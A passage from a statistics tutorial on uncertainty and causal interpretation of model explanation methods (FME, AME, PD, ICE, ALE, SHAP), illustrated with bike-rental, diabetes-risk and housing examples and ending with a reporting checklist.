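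### Confidence intervals for a fixed model

Scholbeck and colleagues give a confidence interval for the conditional average marginal effect (cAME), the mean FME in a subgroup:

cAME ± t · SD / √n

Here SD is the standard deviation of the FMEs in the subgroup, n is the number of cases, and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval with several hundred cases, t is about 1.97.

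In the bike-rental forest, 5 °C of warming raises predicted rentals on the cooler days by an average of 728, with a standard deviation of 437 across days. The published averages imply about 372 such days, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 728 ± 45 for the average effect. This interval is probably too narrow, because the tree that split the days into groups with different effects was fitted to the same days used to estimate those effects.

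The formula also treats the forest as fixed, which is a bigger problem. In a linear regression with a coefficient of 0.3 points per kilogram, losing 5 kg lowers every patient's prediction by exactly 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the FMEs is zero, so the interval has no width, whether the analyst trained the regression on ten patients or ten thousand. That interval is correct for the fitted model, but data from ten patients provide very little information about the true coefficient.

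### Including the uncertainty of training

For models with coefficients, the delta method converts the uncertainty in the coefficients into uncertainty in the effect. If only one coefficient β is uncertain,

SE(effect) ≈ |∂effect/∂β| · SE(β)

In the logistic regression where each kilogram adds 0.1 to the log-odds, losing 5 kg lowers the risk of a patient at 50% by 12.2 points, to 37.8%. If we treat the starting risk as known, the derivative of this effect with respect to the coefficient is 5 × 0.378 × 0.622 = 1.18. If the coefficient has a standard error of 0.02, the standard error of the effect is 1.18 × 0.02, or about 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is 12.2 ± 4.6 points.

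This calculation depends on the model having the right form. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) recommends the delta method or the bootstrap for parametric models that the analyst specified in advance, and warns that a wrong form biases the estimates.

The bootstrap works without coefficients. The analyst draws cases from the original data with replacement, trains a new model on them, recomputes the effect, and repeats this many times. Retraining is essential because resampling the FMEs of a single model leaves out the training variance, as the cAME formula does.

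The bootstrap can still give intervals that are too narrow, because the retrained models share many of their training cases. Molnar and colleagues therefore use a correction. With m retrained models, they estimate the variance of the average PD value as

(1/m + n_test/n_train) · (variance of the m PD values)

Without the correction, the first factor would be just 1/m. For 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the data and evaluated on the rest, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide. In a simulation with random forests and 1,000 cases, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the target value only 38% of the time without the correction and 87% with it. The target was the average curve over all the models the training procedure could produce, so even a corrected interval leaves out the bias.

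Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 retrained models. Using many more makes the intervals too narrow again, because the data contain limited information.

They also tested intervals based only on the variance of a linear regression's coefficients. With 200 cases and a correctly specified model, these intervals contained the true height of the PD curve 34% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals from retraining. They were too narrow because they left out the sampling variance. In such a model, this is a problem for levels but not for changes, because the height of the curve depends on the other features' averages in the sample, whereas a step of h changes every prediction by β·h.

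*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) derives intervals for a type of boosted model that adds up separate feature effects, without retraining the model. Multiplying the width of these intervals by √2 gives an interval for the result of a new model trained on independent data, since the original and new models contribute the same variance.

The choice of model also adds uncertainty. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) proposes averaging the PD curves of all models that perform almost as well as the best one, then resampling the models to get an interval. The interval shows how much the curve depends on which of these models the analyst picks.

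### Confounders and mediators

Lowering humidity by 10 percentage points raises the bike forest's predictions by 108 rentals a day on average. Löwe and colleagues warn that this may not be the causal effect of drier air, because temperature influences both humidity and people's willingness to cycle. A variable that influences both the feature and the outcome is called a confounder.

Temperature is also a feature of the forest, so the FME for humidity holds it fixed. This removes the confounding to the extent that the forest has learned to separate the two effects. The analyst can't hold fixed a confounder that is missing from the data, such as the number of hours it rained. The rental company can still use the association to decide how many bikes to provide on a dry day, since that requires only a good prediction.

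Part of temperature's effect on rentals may pass through humidity, which would make humidity a mediator. The 307 extra rentals predicted for 5 °C of warming leave out that part, because humidity is held fixed. Zhao and Hastie call the effect with the mediator held fixed the controlled direct effect, and the effect through all routes the total effect. The joint step, which also lowers humidity by 10 points, comes closer to the total effect only if 5 °C of warming actually lowers humidity by that much.

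Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In data on 506 areas of Boston, house prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest this effect is indirect, for example because urban areas have more crime. But in a random forest's ICE curves, which hold the crime rate and other features fixed, predicted prices fall with distance.

The outcome may also influence the feature. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimates may be good, but giving a student a few extra points wouldn't change how long they had studied.

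### When a curve or an average change is causal

The PD formula is identical to the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. Zhao and Hastie use this to state when the PD curve of a good model shows the total effect of setting a feature to each value:

- None of the other features is a direct or indirect effect of that feature.
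- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links that connects the feature to the outcome and starts with an influence on the feature.

The second condition usually means including the common causes of the feature and the outcome, but adding every available variable can introduce bias. Suppose a genetic trait and a stressful job both cause poor sleep but are otherwise unrelated. Among people who sleep equally badly, those without the trait are more likely to have a stressful job. Holding sleep fixed therefore creates an association between the trait and the job, which can distort the estimated effect of either.

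Analysts can't tell from the data alone whether these conditions hold, so they need outside knowledge of what causes what. Zhao and Hastie stress that PD and ICE plots can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

ALE needs different assumptions. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, interprets ALE as an accumulation of small direct effects. Under this interpretation, the plotted feature can influence the other features, but they must not influence it or share an unmeasured cause with it.

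The causal counterpart of an AME is the effect of a modified treatment policy, which changes each person's exposure from its current value. *The causal effects of modified treatment policies under network interference* (2024) defines this effect as the average difference between the outcome after the change and the outcome that actually occurred. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, give three conditions for estimating it from observational data:

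- **Consistency:** people who already have a certain exposure have the same outcomes as they would if someone had set it to that value.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** among people with the same other features, exposure is unrelated to the outcomes they would have at each exposure level.
- **Positivity:** the new exposure values also occur among people with the same other features.

Under these conditions, the average outcome after a shift of h is the mean of Q(xᵢ + h, cᵢ), where Q is the true average outcome at given feature values. Replacing Q with the fitted model and subtracting the mean of the current predictions gives the AME. The other features, cᵢ, must predate the change in exposure, so they can't include mediators.

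Consistency is doubtful for weight, because losing 5 kg through exercise may affect diabetes risk differently from losing 5 kg through illness. Positivity is easier to satisfy for an AME than for a PD curve, because the AME needs comparable people only at each person's shifted value, while the curve needs them at every value it covers. But positivity becomes harder to satisfy as the analyst adds features to control for confounding.

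Hoffman and colleagues point out that a uniform reduction always fails this condition at the bottom of the range, because it moves the lowest values below any that were observed. One solution is to change only some cases, for example by shortening lung operations that last more than an hour. This is reasonable if the revised policy is of interest, but it doesn't estimate the effect of shortening every operation.

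Koo and colleagues keep the original policy and report a range instead. Suppose a patient's step ends 4 kg below the weights with enough data, and true risk changes by at most 0.5 points per kilogram. Her risk after the step is then within 2 points of the risk at the nearest well-supported weight. Koo and colleagues applied this approach to pesticide exposure and hypertension in mothers. Standard methods suggested that some exposures were protective, but this result disappeared once the analysis allowed for modest changes in risk outside the well-supported region.

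### "If you lose 5 kg"

Readers are probably more likely to read causation into an FME than into a curve. A PD plot shows predicted risk at different weights, and readers have to imagine losing weight themselves. An FME reported as "If you lose 5 kg, your predicted risk falls by 1.5 points" already describes that action, and is addressed to the person who might take it.

Advising a patient to lose weight on the basis of an FME assumes that losing weight would lower her risk, which the FME can't justify unless the causal conditions hold. A safer wording is "the model predicts a risk 1.5 points lower for someone who weighs 5 kg less but is otherwise the same as you". Even if all the conditions hold, the figure estimates the average effect among people with her recorded features, and the effect on her may differ.

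### What to report

Whatever the method, a report should describe the model and its prediction error on new cases, and state which of the three claims it is making. For a claim about an intervention, it should also list the assumed confounders and mediators. Any confidence interval needs a note on whether it includes retraining. The other details depend on the method:

| Method | Cases used | Step or grid | Baseline | Exclusions and warnings |
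|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Whose curves the plot shows | Grid values | Reference value, if centred | Parts of the curves in regions with little data |
| PD | Cases in the average, and whether they are training data | Grid values | Constant subtracted, if centred | Cases left out, and unlikely feature combinations |
| ALE | Cases in the average, and whether they are training data | Number and boundaries of intervals | Constant subtracted, if centred | Intervals with few or no cases |
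| SHAP | Cases explained | Number of sampled subsets or orders | Reference data, and how the software fills in missing features | Unlikely feature combinations |
| FME | The case and its current values | Size and direction of the step for each feature | The case's current prediction | Result of the extrapolation test |
| AME or cAME | Cases in the average, and the rule defining any subgroup | Size and direction of the step for each feature | Each case's current prediction | Number of cases excluded, and why |

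For the 5 °C step in the bike forest, this means stating that the average covers 683 of the 731 days, explaining why the other 48 are missing, and giving the forest's prediction error on days outside its training data.
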